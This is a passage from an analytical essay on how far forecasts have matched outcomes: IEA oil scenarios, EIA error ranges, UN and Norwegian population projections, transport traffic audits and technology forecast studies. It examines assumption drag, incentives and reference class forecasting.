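The main scenarios in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* show how much one forecasting system's results can vary when only the assumptions change. The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies already in place, while the Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have announced but not yet carried out.

DieselNet's *IEA releases World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) reports that under current policies, oil demand would reach 113 million barrels a day in 2050, about 13% more than in 2024. Argus Media reports that under stated policies, demand would peak at 102 million around 2030 and fall to about 97 million by 2050. A difference in growth of only about 0.6 percentage points a year produces this gap of 16 million barrels a day, which is large enough to matter to anyone investing in an oil field.

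Policy explains only part of the gap between the scenarios. In the Current Policies Scenario, the agency also assumes that obstacles such as weak infrastructure and a lack of financing will slow the spread of new technology. It also changes its assumptions from one edition to the next. In the 2024 outlook, oil demand in 2050 under stated policies was 93 million barrels a day, and a year later the agency revised that figure by an amount equal to a quarter of that gap.

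The IEA had not used the Current Policies Scenario since 2019. The think tank NCEA (2026) argues that without it, the outlooks contained no scenario in which the world stayed on its actual path. It also argues that the agency predicted an early peak in oil demand because it assumed countries would meet their goals for moving away from fossil fuels. Critics of the IEA's solar forecasts made nearly the opposite complaint, that the agency expected too little change. Both criticisms could be right, since demand for oil and solar power can grow at the same time.

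The reply that scenarios are not forecasts is weaker for the IEA's stated policies scenario than for its current policies scenario. Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* explains that the stated policies scenario includes announced policies that the agency judges likely to be implemented. That judgment is a prediction about governments, and outsiders can fairly score it. The scenario's peak in oil demand depends mainly on the spread of electric vehicles in China, so they can check that assumption against car sales there long before 2050.

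### Ranges based on past errors

*Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios with outcomes for 18 quantities in the EIA's outlooks. In editions from 2003 to 2014, the actual value fell between the highest and lowest scenarios only 14% of the time. Users often read the gap between those scenarios as the range of likely outcomes.

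They compared this with ranges built from the EIA's past errors, a method that requires no knowledge of how the agency's model works. Suppose the EIA's five-year projections of electricity sales have had errors with a standard deviation of 10%, and its new projection is 4,000 billion kilowatt-hours. Actual sales will be 3,636 billion if the projection is 10% too high and 4,444 billion if it is 10% too low. If the errors follow a normal distribution and future errors resemble past ones, sales should fall between those two figures about two thirds of the time.

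Kaack and colleagues calculated the ranges from earlier errors and scored them on later outcomes. A range scored well if most of its probability was close to the actual value. Normal distributions based on past errors scored significantly better than the scenarios for nearly all the quantities. The EIA has since adopted the approach, and its 2022 review includes the standard deviation of its errors at each horizon.

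The test also included a forecast that each quantity would stay at its latest value. This beat the EIA's reference case for 10 of the 18 quantities. Forecasting no change assumes zero growth, which happened to suit the period, and Kaack and colleagues explain the result in much the same way. The result is therefore weaker evidence against elaborate models than it may seem. For electricity sales, which had been flat for years, the no-change forecast was clearly the best. If demand started to grow again, a forecaster who had learned to expect no growth would forecast too low, and would have little reason to expect that error because most past errors were overestimates.

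Correcting the EIA's projections for their past bias made them less accurate in most cases. For example, in the EIA's *AEO Retrospective Review* of editions up to 2011, 62% of projections of American crude oil production were too high. A forecaster who lowered the next projection to compensate would have done so just as shale production began to surge. By the 2022 review, only 32% were too high.

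Kaack and colleagues had only about 30 years of outlooks, and they warn that past errors may be a poor guide if the energy system or the forecasting process changes. Data are even scarcer for long horizons. *Detail or uncertainty?* (2022), a study of energy system models, took the most extreme five-year errors in official British projections of energy demand and extended them in a straight line to 15 years, which triples them. Tripling is about right if the error in the growth rate stays constant. If the growth rate keeps shifting at random, as in the model used earlier to separate drag from horizon, the typical error at 15 years is almost five times the error at 5 years. Starting from extreme errors gives the British ranges some margin, but they could still be too narrow.

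An uncertainty range that comes from the forecasting model alone can fail badly, even at short horizons. *Projection of global daily CO2 emissions in 2026* (2026) used a statistical forecasting program called Prophet to estimate annual emissions from data up to September, and tested it on the years 2021 to 2025. The model's range should have contained the outcome 68% of the time, but it missed in all five years. If the range had been sound and the years independent, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance of five misses. Prophet predicted emissions on individual days better than a simple seasonal forecast did, but its average error for the whole year was more than twice the seasonal forecast's.

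The researchers then widened the range for 2026 by 264 million tonnes at each end, the furthest any of the five earlier outcomes had fallen outside its forecast range. The same widening would have brought all five outcomes inside their ranges, but only because the researchers chose it to fit those outcomes, so testing it will require data from new years.

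## Population forecasts compared with outcomes

Most agencies that forecast national populations use the same procedure, the cohort-component method. The forecaster starts with the number of people of each sex in each age group, often five years wide, and then repeats four steps:

1. Move each group up to the next age group, after subtracting the people who will die at the assumed death rate for their age and sex.
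2. Add the assumed number of immigrants of each age and subtract the emigrants.
3. Multiply the number of women in each age group by an assumed birth rate to get the number of births. The babies who survive become the new youngest group.
4. Use the result as the starting population for the next five years.

Suppose a country has 100,000 women aged 25 to 29. If 99.5% of them survive the next five years, and 1,000 more arrive than leave, there will be 100,500 women aged 30 to 34 five years later. If the women have an average of 0.1 children a year, they will have about 50,000 children over the five years.

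IUSSP's *Accuracy of forecasts*, course material from the International Union for the Scientific Study of Population, describes the method as an accounting procedure with a correct answer for any given set of assumptions. A forecast can therefore be wrong only if the starting population or the assumed rates of birth, death or migration are wrong. This makes population forecasts an unusually clear test of the claim that assumptions matter most, but also a weak one, because there are few other possible sources of error. A more informative question is which assumptions failed, and whether forecasters already had data that contradicted them.

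A wrong birth rate takes decades to have its full effect. If a forecast assumes a birth rate that is 20% too high, after five years it has 20% too many children under five, but the older groups are still right, so the total is only slightly too high. About 30 years later, those extra children are parents. The forecast then has 20% too many young mothers, each having 20% too many children, which makes births 44% too high.

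### The unforeseen fall in birth rates

In 1973 the United Nations forecast a world population of 6.49 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.09 billion, so the forecast was less than 7% too high. But it started from 1965, when the population was already more than half that size. The UN expected growth of 3.2 billion over the 35 years, and actual growth was about 2.7 billion, so it overestimated growth by nearly a fifth. These figures also imply that its starting population was about 0.1 billion too low, which offset part of that overestimate in the total for 2000.

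By Stoto's measure, the UN's forecast of the growth rate was too high by about 0.27 percentage points a year, roughly a ninth of the error in the official American energy forecast of 1972.

The main cause was the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at the birth rates of a given year. The UN expected it to fall from 4.7 in the late 1960s to 3.3 in the late 1990s. By later estimates it fell from 4.9 to 2.8, so the UN had forecast only two thirds of the decline.

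Assumption drag probably doesn't explain why the UN forecast published in 1973 missed the decline. Keilman's list of UN forecasts shows that the UN prepared the forecast in 1968, before the decline. But a planner who first read it in 1973 was getting assumptions that were already five years old.

Successive forecasts of the birth rate for the same years provide a better test. Keilman's figures for the world, converted to births per 1,000 people, show how far each forecast was too high, or too low where the figure is negative:

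| Forecast prepared in | 1970–75 | 1975–80 | 1980–85 | 1985–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 1968 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 1973 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1978 | – | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 1980 | – | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| 1982 | – | – | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| 1984 | – | – | −0.5 | −0.9 |

In 1973 the UN estimated the birth rate of the early 1970s almost correctly but underestimated how far it would fall in the next five years. By 1978 it had corrected most of the error, and from 1982 its birth rates were slightly too low. If this was assumption drag, it lasted about one round of forecasts. Keilman compared the forecasts with data the UN had revised by 1994, so some of the error reflects facts the forecasters could not have known.

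The evidence for assumption drag is stronger in Europe. Birth rates there began to fall sharply in the mid-1960s, and Keilman finds that the UN's forecasts starting from 1965 and 1970 overestimated them by 3 and 2 births per 1,000 respectively. The UN prepared the second forecast in 1973, several years after the decline began. The US National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) reports the effect on the age structure. UN forecasts 15 years ahead for Europe and Northern America overestimated the number of children under five by 12% on average and underestimated the number of people aged 80 and over by 12%.

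The forecasts had too few old people because their assumptions about mortality were too pessimistic. World life expectancy in the late 1980s was 63.0 years, but five successive UN forecasts, prepared between 1973 and 1984, all put it between 60.4 and 61.1, with no clear improvement as the date approached. Keilman's figures suggest that the main cause was poor data on how long people were living at the time, rather than drag in the assumed trend. Each forecast was already about two years or more too low in its first five years, and from there the 1973 forecast had life expectancy rising slightly faster than it really did.

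Forecasters made the opposite mistake for the Soviet Union. The National Research Council reports that life expectancy there had stayed between 67.5 and 69.5 years since 1970, although every forecast since then had assumed that it would rise. This is much closer to assumption drag, although poor Soviet data may have kept forecasters from seeing the stagnation clearly.

### Why world totals look so accurate

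An appendix to the council's study, *Accuracy of Population Projections from the 1970s to the 1990s*, covers nine sets of country forecasts by the UN, the World Bank and the US Census Bureau. The country forecasts missed by an average of 5% after 5 years, 9% after 15 years and 14% after 25 years. Yet Bulatao's *Visible and Invisible Sources of Error in World Population Projections* reports that 11 forecasts of world population in 2000 missed by an average of only 2.6%, although some were made more than 40 years in advance.

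Forecasts of total population are more accurate than forecasts for individual countries mainly because errors in different countries cancel. Suppose two countries have 50 million people each, and a forecaster puts one 10% too high and the other 8% too low. The average country error is 9%, but the total is only 1% too high. Something like this happened with Nigeria and China. Forecasters put Nigeria's population far too high until the 1991 census, which counted 88 million people instead of the 123 million they had expected. In most of the forecasts Bulatao examined, China's starting population was too low.

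Migration errors cancel completely in a world total if the forecast has equal numbers of immigrants and emigrants worldwide. Large countries also have more influence on the total and are easier to forecast. The council found an average 20-year error of 4% for countries with at least 100 million people and 19% for those with under a million.

Errors can also cancel within a country. When a country develops faster than forecasters expect, births and deaths both tend to fall faster too. The forecast then has too many births, which raises the projected population, and too many deaths, which lowers it. The typical country forecast was about 7% off, but Bulatao estimates that it would have been 13% off if the errors in all the components had pushed in the same direction.

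An error of 2.6% for the world is therefore weak evidence that the assumptions were sound. The errors also did not fully cancel out. All the UN forecasts of the 2000 population that the council reviewed were too high, mainly because fertility in several countries had fallen faster than expected.

The appendix also separates the effect of a forecast's date from that of its horizon, which Ascher's comparison of newer and older forecasts could not do. The horizon mattered far more than the date. Ten years ahead, the average country error was 9.3% for the UN's 1973 forecast, 6.5% for its 1980 forecast and 6.7% for its 1984 forecast. The 1994 forecast did better, at 4.1%, but the data for scoring it appeared so soon afterwards that they may contain the same mistakes. Even for a fixed target year, newer forecasts were not always better. The UN's forecasts from the mid-1980s came closer to the world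 population of 2000 than those from around 1990.

At long horizons, forecasters' assumptions were more accurate than assuming that each country would keep growing at its latest rate. With errors in the starting population removed, their 25-year forecasts were off by 12.6%, compared with 18.9% for the constant growth rate. At five years, the two errors were almost equal.

### Which inputs caused the error

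Bulatao extends the formula for errors in the growth rate by splitting growth into births, deaths and migration. If asterisks mark the forecast values, $P_0$ is the starting population, and $b$, $d$ and $m$ are the average annual rates of birth, death and net migration, then after $t$ years

$$\ln\frac{P_t^*}{P_t} = \ln\frac{P_0^*}{P_0} + (b^*-b)\,t - (d^*-d)\,t + (m^*-m)\,t$$

A 20-year forecast might have a starting population that is 3% too high, a birth rate too high by 3 per 1,000, a death rate too high by 2 per 1,000, and correct migration. The terms are 0.03, 0.06 and −0.04, which add up to 0.05, so the forecast is about 5% too high. Without the minus sign, they add up to 0.13, which corresponds to an error of 14%. Because the errors partly cancel, an auditor who looks only at the total population will miss most of the error.

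The National Research Council instead used a regression and found that errors in the starting population explain at least 60% of the bias in 5-year forecasts, about 40% at 10 years, 20% at 20 years and 10% at 30 years. The assumed rates account for most of the rest. Fertility assumptions caused three to four times as much error as mortality assumptions, and migration assumptions caused at least as much as fertility assumptions. Bulatao's method gives much the same ranking, but the starting population matters less in short forecasts.

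In 38% of cases, the appendix reports, migration forecasts were wrong about whether more people would enter a country or leave it. The average error was five times as large in countries that had gone through a sudden change in population growth, such as Kuwait, which Iraq invaded, or Liberia, which had a civil war. Forecasters could not have predicted an invasion from more recent migration figures, so much of this error came from unexpected events rather than assumption drag.

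Bulatao's most important result for Ascher's claim is that errors in the starting population and in the starting birth, death and migration rates together account for more than half of all the error in forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Forecasters have to choose these current rates before deciding how they will change. They may have used some outdated rates when better figures existed, which would be assumption drag, but in countries without a recent census or survey, better figures often did not exist.

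### Norway's projections from 1996 to 2018

Norway has excellent data on its current population because residents have to register. Errors in its forecasts are therefore unlikely to come from the starting population, so its record is a better test of the forecasters' assumptions. *Assessing the Accuracy of National Population Projections* (Thomas, Syse and colleagues, 2022) compared the main version of each of 12 projections by Norway's national statistics agency, Statistics Norway, with what happened.

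Errors in forecasting migration had the largest effect, at times putting the total population off by more than 4% after ten years. Errors in births mostly put it off by less than 1%, and errors in deaths by less than 0.5%. The projections made between 1996 and 2005 missed the wave of workers who came after the European Union admitted eastern European countries in 2004. The wave surprised the forecasters who made projections before then. The 2005 projection is harder to excuse, although its forecasters had little more than a year of new data.

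In 2008, Statistics Norway began making full use of an econometric model that links immigration to Norway's economy relative to other countries' economies. The first projection of this kind was the most accurate of all over five to ten years. But forecasters still had to supply an assumption about the economy, and in 2009 and 2010 they assumed that Norway's would weaken and that fewer people would come. Immigration stayed high, so the projections were too low again. In 2016 the forecasters made the opposite mistake. They added extra migrants because of the refugee crisis, but many of the expected refugees never arrived or did not get permission to stay.

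Projected life expectancy was too low every time, though the gap has narrowed. Thomas and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the removal of older data from the mortality model. The forecasters had used figures going back to 1950, then dropped the years before 1968 in the 2014 projection and those before 1990 in the 2016 projection.

Norway's fertility rate fell from 1.98 in 2009 to 1.53 in 2019, and projections made during the decline were consistently too high. Forecasters tended to assume that fertility would stay near its level of the previous year. Thomas and colleagues call this the opposite of assumption drag because it treats short-term fluctuations as permanent changes. That description would fit if fertility had recovered, but it kept falling, so the forecasts look more like the IEA's solar projections, which combined a current starting level with an outdated assumption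 that it would hold.

### Do low birth rates recover?

The same dispute is under way in Britain. The Social Market Foundation's *The ONS is too optimistic about the UK’s demographic prospects* criticizes projections by the Office for National Statistics (ONS) that start from 2022. Its author, who runs a consulting firm that sells rival forecasts, points out that since 2010 the ONS had kept projecting stable fertility while fertility fell. In the projection starting from 2016, the rate for 2023 was 1.79. The actual rate was probably between 1.41 and 1.45, about 20% lower. The ONS has since lowered its starting point to about 1.4, but it still expects a gradual long-term rise. The author expects a decline because housing remains expensive, young adults are doing badly economically and fewer people are marrying.

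He finds the same pattern in the ONS's mortality assumptions. Life expectancy for boys born in England was 79.3 years in both 2012 and 2023, yet every projection since 2012 has assumed a steady rise. This is fairly clear assumption drag, although the ONS did reduce the expected annual gain from 0.18 to 0.12 years.

The ONS replies that its projections are not forecasts and that it bases its assumptions on observed trends. This does not explain why fertility should rise, since the observed trend was downward. Statistics Norway's procedure provides more of a reason. Its forecasters consult fertility experts, choose a long-term level based on historical trends and theories about what affects births, and assume the rate will move gradually toward it. They expect fertility to fluctuate around that level, so when the rate is unusually low, they expect some recovery. Norway's rate has recovered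 before, rising from 1.75 in 2002 to 1.98 in 2009.

Another reason to expect recovery is that women may be having children later, not having fewer. Suppose every woman has two children, but the average age at birth rises by 0.1 years every year. The births are then spread over more calendar years, and the total fertility rate drops to 1.8. When the age stops rising, the rate returns to 2. Norwegian women have been postponing births, but Thomas and colleagues report that fewer of them are having three or more children, and an end to postponement would not by itself reverse that part of the decline.

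The British critic thought the ONS was too pessimistic about the short run. Early figures suggested to him that births had risen in 2024, and his firm expected a fertility rate of 1.46 to 1.49 in the mid-2020s, compared with the ONS's 1.41 to 1.43. A forecaster could infer little about the long-term rate from a single year, whether good or bad.

Economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick have since raised similar doubts about the UN's projections for the world, in a paper described in Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. The UN's 2024 projections put world fertility at 2.23 children per woman in 2026. After adding recent birth registrations from countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines, the economists put it at 2.19 at most. They estimate that the population needs about 2.20 to replace itself, but concede that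 differences this small are within the measurement error.

The economists and the UN differ far more about future population than about current fertility. If current trends continue, the economists expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. The UN's main projection peaks at 10.29 billion in 2084. Their current fertility figures differ by less than 2%, which is far too little to explain a gap of nearly 1.3 billion people, so almost all of the gap must come from assumptions about how fertility will change. The UN's low-fertility projection, which peaks at 8.95 billion in 2053, is close to the economists' figure.

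The economists point out that the UN has repeatedly lowered its population projections. Between the 2015 and 2024 editions, its projection of world population in 2100 fell from 11.21 billion to 10.18 billion. Forecasters who make full use of new data should revise upward about as often as downward, so a long run of cuts would suggest that the UN has been too slow to adjust.

But the economists' alternative also depends on an assumption. They find that fertility is in long-term decline in 219 of 236 countries and territories, falling by an average of about 0.062 children per woman a year. At that pace, Mexico's fertility rate, which was 1.51 in 2025, would reach zero in about 24 years. The decline has to slow at some point, so anyone forecasting the population of 2100 has to assume when it will slow and at what level.

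## Transport and technology forecasts compared with outcomes

A traffic forecast can fail in more ways than a population forecast. The model may be wrong about how many drivers will switch to a new train line, or the forecaster may be working for someone who wants it built.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues examined 210 transport projects in 14 countries, 27 of them rail lines and the rest roads, bridges and tunnels. The projects opened between 1969 and 1998 and cost about 59 billion dollars. For each one, the researchers compared traffic in the first year with the forecast decision-makers had when they approved the project. The researchers started with 485 projects but rejected 275 because the data were unclear or not comparable.

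Each error is a percentage of the forecast. If forecasters expect 100,000 passengers and 50,000 come, traffic is 50% below forecast, which means the forecast was 100% higher than actual traffic.

| | Rail | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between traffic and forecast | −51% | +9.5% |
| Projects off by more than 20% | 84% | 50% |
| Projects off by more than 40% | 72% | 25% |
| Projects off by more than 60% | 40% | 13% |

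The rail figures leave out two German lines that the researchers treated as outliers. With them included, rail traffic averaged 39.5% below forecast, which implies that the two lines carried about twice as many passengers as expected. Road forecasts were often far off too, but in both directions. Traffic was more than 20% below forecast on 21% of the roads and more than 20% above it on 28%.

Rail forecasts did not become more accurate over the 30 years, although with only 27 lines the study could have missed a modest improvement. Road forecasts seemed to get worse toward the end of the period, with large underestimates in Denmark after 1980.

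### Danish roads after the oil crises

Danish forecasters recalibrated their models to the falling traffic of the 1970s. Traffic then boomed, and the inaccuracy of their forecasts rose from 3% to 55%. A wrong growth rate could cause an error this large only if it was far off or compounded for many years. If a road opened eight years after the forecast, the assumed growth rate would have to be about 5.5 percentage points a year too low for traffic to end up 55% above forecast. For example, the forecaster might have expected traffic to fall by 1% a year when it grew by 4.5%. If the road opened after five years, the rate would have to be almost 9 points too low, and something else was probably wrong as well.

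The forecasters' first mistake was to treat a temporary fluctuation as a change in trend. Ignoring the new data and keeping the old growth rate would probably have produced a better forecast, though it would have looked like assumption drag at the time.

How much of the later error came from assumption drag depends on when forecasters made each forecast. In 1980, just after the second oil crisis, they had good reason to expect weak traffic. By 1986 they had seen several years of recovery, and anyone still using the 1970s calibration was ignoring data that contradicted it. Separating drag from errors that were reasonable at the time would require the growth rates forecasters used in each year, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues don't give.

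The oil crises alone can't explain the Danish errors, because the other countries with data went through the same crises without a similar rise in inaccuracy. This fits the explanation that Danish forecasters overreacted. But the study also found that forecasts tended to underestimate traffic most on smaller road projects. If Denmark was building smaller roads in the 1980s, that could account for some of the change.

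### Incentives as a rival explanation

Forecasts that assume an outdated growth rate will be too high when growth slows and too low when it speeds up. Road forecasts erred in both directions, as one would expect from either assumption drag or ordinary uncertainty. But forecasters overestimated traffic on more than nine in ten of the 25 rail lines. If high and low forecasts were equally likely and the lines were independent, the chance of so many overestimates would be about 1 in 100,000.

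Assumption drag could still produce errors in one direction if rail kept losing passengers to cars, but forecasters would have had to miss this for 30 years, while most of their forecasts were too high by more than two thirds. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think incentives are a better explanation. Rail projects tend to compete harder for public money than roads do, so their promoters gain more from a high forecast. The same researchers had earlier found that rail promoters also greatly underestimated costs. Outdated assumptions might explain either error, but it would be a coincidence if both made rail projects look better.

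The researchers also collected explanations for the errors in 234 projects, some from project managers and some from earlier studies. For rail, the most common explanation was uncertainty about where passengers would travel to and from, and the researchers add that forecasters often adapt this part of the model to fit policies that favor rail. The second most common was deliberately slanted forecasts. For roads, the usual explanations were uncertainty about how many trips people would make and how nearby land would be used. Forecasters blamed the uncertainty about trips on old and incomplete data, which is closer to assumption drag. This evidence is fairly weak, since people may not know or admit why a forecast failed.

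Honest forecasters could produce a similar pattern if governments build only the projects with the highest forecasts. Suppose ten proposed lines would each carry 100,000 passengers, and forecasters overestimate five by 30% and underestimate the other five by 30%. If the government funds only the lines with forecasts above 100,000, every line it builds will have a forecast 30% too high, even though the forecasts were unbiased on average. This selection effect could explain part of the rail result. It would have to be much stronger for rail than for roads, which is possible if rail projects face more competition for funds.

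Incentives may also affect a forecast through its assumptions. *Empirical Accuracy of Travel Forecasts* cites the analyst David Schmitt, who says that American transit forecasters typically accept the inputs they receive without review, and that many of those inputs are too optimistic. If a promoter supplies a population forecast that is too high, even a sound model will predict too many passengers. Ascher would be right that a core assumption caused the error, but newer data would not fix it, because the promoter did not choose the assumption for its accuracy.

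It can be hard to tell whether forecasters keep an old assumption through drag or because it suits them. Streetsblog's *4 ways road builders game the numbers to justify highways* (2016), from an advocacy site, accuses almost every state transportation department of keeping to historic traffic trends when there was good reason to think circumstances were changing. An old, high growth rate also helps a department justify a wider road. Michigan's department told a newspaper that it expected traffic to grow by 9% a year on a highway it wanted to widen. When Streetsblog asked about this, the department changed the figure to 10% over 25 years, or about 0.4% a year. At 9% a year, traffic would have increased more than eightfold in that time, so the first figure may have been a mistake.

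### Reference class forecasting

For planners who do want accurate forecasts, Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend reference class forecasting, a method inspired by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on biased judgment. The planner finds a group of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and uses that distribution to forecast the new project's results.

Kahneman's own example is a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum. The members estimated they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert in curriculum development, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team finished after eight years.

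A city planning its first subway could use the 25 rail lines in the same way. If its own model forecasts 100,000 passengers a day, adjusting for the average error on those lines would lower the forecast to about 49,000. The errors had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, so if they follow a normal distribution, there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the subway will carry between about 21,000 and 77,000 passengers a day. The city can make this adjustment without knowing which assumption is wrong, or even whether the problem is in the assumptions or the model, but it has to assume that the new forecast is as biased as the old ones.

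Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that reference class forecasting has proven more accurate than conventional forecasting. They cite psychological research in which people made more accurate forecasts after answering simple questions about similar cases. They had found no genuine reference class forecasts of transport demand, so the method was still untested in that area. A later literature review by the US National Academies lists further recommendations of the method and notes that highways need their own reference class, separate from public transport.

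Early results from an American government study, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite, allow a rough check of the effect of cutting every rail passenger forecast by 51%. Of 19 newer rail projects, 13 carried less than 80% of the passengers forecast, and six carried at least 80%. The cut would have improved the forecasts for lines with very large shortfalls. But those six lines would have carried at least 63% more passengers than the corrected forecasts, so the cut would have replaced six fairly good forecasts, or at least ones that weren't far too high, with bad ones.

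The method also does little to stop forecasters who want a high number, because promoters who know that a reviewer will halve their forecast can double it first. For such cases, Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose independent review, professional penalties for deceptive forecasts, and private investors who put up at least a third of the money without a government guarantee.

### A larger audit of road forecasts

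*The changing accuracy of traffic forecasts* covers 1,291 road projects in the United States and Europe. Actual traffic averaged 6% below forecast, and the average error, regardless of direction, was 17%.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues had found road traffic 9.5% above forecast, so a planner who used their roads as a reference class would have raised her forecasts by that percentage. For the projects in the new database, this would have increased the average traffic shortfall from 6% to about 14%. Like the EIA's oil forecasts, these road forecasts would have become less accurate if corrected for past bias.

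A National Academies report based on the same database finds that road forecasts improved over time. For roads that opened in the 1990s, forecasts missed by an average of 28%, and traffic averaged 15% above forecast. But the researchers give two reasons to doubt that forecasters became more skilled. The more recent data include more routine projects, such as repaving. Traffic may also have become easier to forecast. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, more people bought cars and more women took jobs, so people drove more than forecasters expected. By the 2000s both trends had largely ended. A forecaster who always assumed that driving per person would stay the same could have become more accurate without changing anything.

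The errors rarely affected how many lanes a road needed. About 95% of the forecasts were accurate to within half a lane, and only 1% were so low that the road would have needed another lane to provide the expected level of service.

Method did make a difference. Forecasts from regional travel models, which simulate trips between places where people live, work and shop, missed by 16.9% on average, compared with 22.2% for forecasts extrapolated from earlier traffic counts. This comparison has the same weakness as Ascher's, because forecasters chose their own methods. Forecasts are also generally more accurate for busy roads, where agencies may be more likely to use a full model. But travel models still had a narrower range of errors when the researchers controlled for other features of the projects, which is evidence against the claim that sophisticated methods add little.

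The travel models may have been more accurate than trend projections partly because of their assumptions. Unlike a trend projection, a travel model needs separate forecasts of population and jobs, so a forecaster who knows that a large employer plans to leave town can include that before traffic falls. The audit did not record how old the inputs were, so it can't show whether this happened.

#### Unemployment and current conditions

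Actual traffic was about 3% lower relative to the forecast for each extra percentage point of unemployment in the year the road opened, and about 1% higher for each extra point in the year of the forecast. The researchers infer that forecasters implicitly assume current economic conditions will last.

If forecasters fully assumed that unemployment would stay at its current level, the second figure should also be about 3%. A forecaster who saw unemployment one point above normal would lower her forecast by 3%, and if unemployment then returned to normal before the road opened, traffic would be about 3% above the forecast. The actual figure of 1% suggests that forecasts respond to current unemployment about a third as much as traffic does. That would be sensible if a third of any unusual unemployment typically remained when the road opened. The result is therefore weak evidence of a mistaken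 assumption, and even weaker evidence of assumption drag.

Unexpected events also caused large errors. The South Bay Expressway, a private toll road in San Diego, opened in November 2007, just before a recession. Traffic across the nearby Mexican border fell, and the operator responded to low demand by raising tolls, which drove away more traffic. The expressway went bankrupt in 2010, although the long-term traffic forecast seems to have been reasonably accurate.

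#### What correct inputs would have changed

The researchers studied five other projects closely enough to estimate how the forecasts would have changed with correct figures for inputs such as employment, population and fuel prices:

| Project | Traffic compared with forecast | After correcting the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Eastown Road Extension, Ohio | −43% | −28% |
| Indian Street Bridge, Florida | −60% | −56% |
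| Central Artery Tunnel, Boston | −16% | −10% |
| Cynthiana Bypass, Kentucky | −27% | −8% |
| US-41, Wisconsin | −5% | −6% |

The researchers conclude that correcting the inputs removed most of the error in four of the five cases, but the figures in their table support this only for Cynthiana. Forecasters there had greatly overestimated the traffic entering from outside the area, a good example of a wrong core assumption. For the Florida bridge, almost all the error remained, and the researchers could not explain it.

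Correct inputs would have cut the average error across the five projects by a little over a quarter, from 30% to 22%. The report's text gives a remaining error of 3% for the Eastown Road extension, but the table gives 28%. If 3% is right, the average falls to 17%, which is still somewhat more than half of the original error. Five projects are too few to establish a general figure, but they don't support the view that wrong inputs caused most of the error in road forecasts. The remaining error may come from the models, from inputs that the researchers did not check, or from chance.

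### Technology forecasts scored by method

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared nine attributes of forecasts, including the method, the horizon and the type of technology. Only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones.

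According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), a 2012 report from a project for the US Department of Defense began with 300 documents. Analysts found 2,092 forecasts in them specific enough to assess, and could check 1,055 against later evidence. Forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion. But the analysts could not build a model that predicted a forecast's accuracy from its attributes, so knowing the method is evidently of limited help.

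Kott and Perconti (2018) explain in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* how Fye and colleagues scored the forecasts. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 38–39% of forecasts up to 10 years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those 11 or more years ahead, even though the longer forecasts were allowed a wider range of years.

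The best method depends on the question. Expert judgment produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. If an expert predicts that a device will be available in 2000 and it arrives in 2006, she was right about the device but wrong about the date. A company deciding whether to start a research program may care mostly about whether the device will arrive, while an investor who needs sales by 2000 may care mostly about the date.

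#### Why scores differ between audits

Kott and Perconti report an average accuracy of 0.76 for forecasts of military technology made 20 to 30 years ahead. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from publications of the 1990s and from one novel. Ten senior US Army scientists each scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, someone had built the system and qualified it through tests, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally.

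Differences in scoring may explain most of the gap between 0.76 and 14%. If a writer predicted in 1996 that armies would have a certain drone by 2020, and it was ready in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a full success. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because their rule would require the drone to arrive between about 2013 and 2027. Kott and Perconti also gave partial credit and removed forecasters' caveats before judging their statements. They did not compare forecasting methods, so their high score does not show which method works best.

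In their audit, forecasts about information technology, such as sensors and command systems, scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for physical technology, such as weapons and vehicles. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found a similar difference in 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Fewer than half arrived on time, but about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct.

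Kott and Perconti quote Albright's explanation that computing was already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. The trend continued for the rest of the century. Forecasters who assumed it would last had a good core assumption, whether they extended the trend on a graph or thought about what cheap computers could do. This supports Ascher's first claim, but the explanation came after the fact, and Kott and Perconti say the reasons for the difference are far from obvious.

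#### Did quantitative methods have newer assumptions?

Someone who forecasts from a numerical trend has to look up the data, so they will probably find a recent growth rate. An expert who relies on memory may still assume the rate from ten years ago. If that is why the quantitative forecasts did better, their advantage came from reducing assumption drag, and an expert with the latest figures might have done just as well. But the published results do not include the growth rates that either group assumed, so this explanation is a guess.

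Trend forecasters may also have done better than experts because the experts faced harder questions. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, an assessment by the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, gives examples of how much old forecasts differ. A 1977 forecast put the average fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon. A 1964 forecast said that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". A trend forecaster can attempt the first question but not the second.

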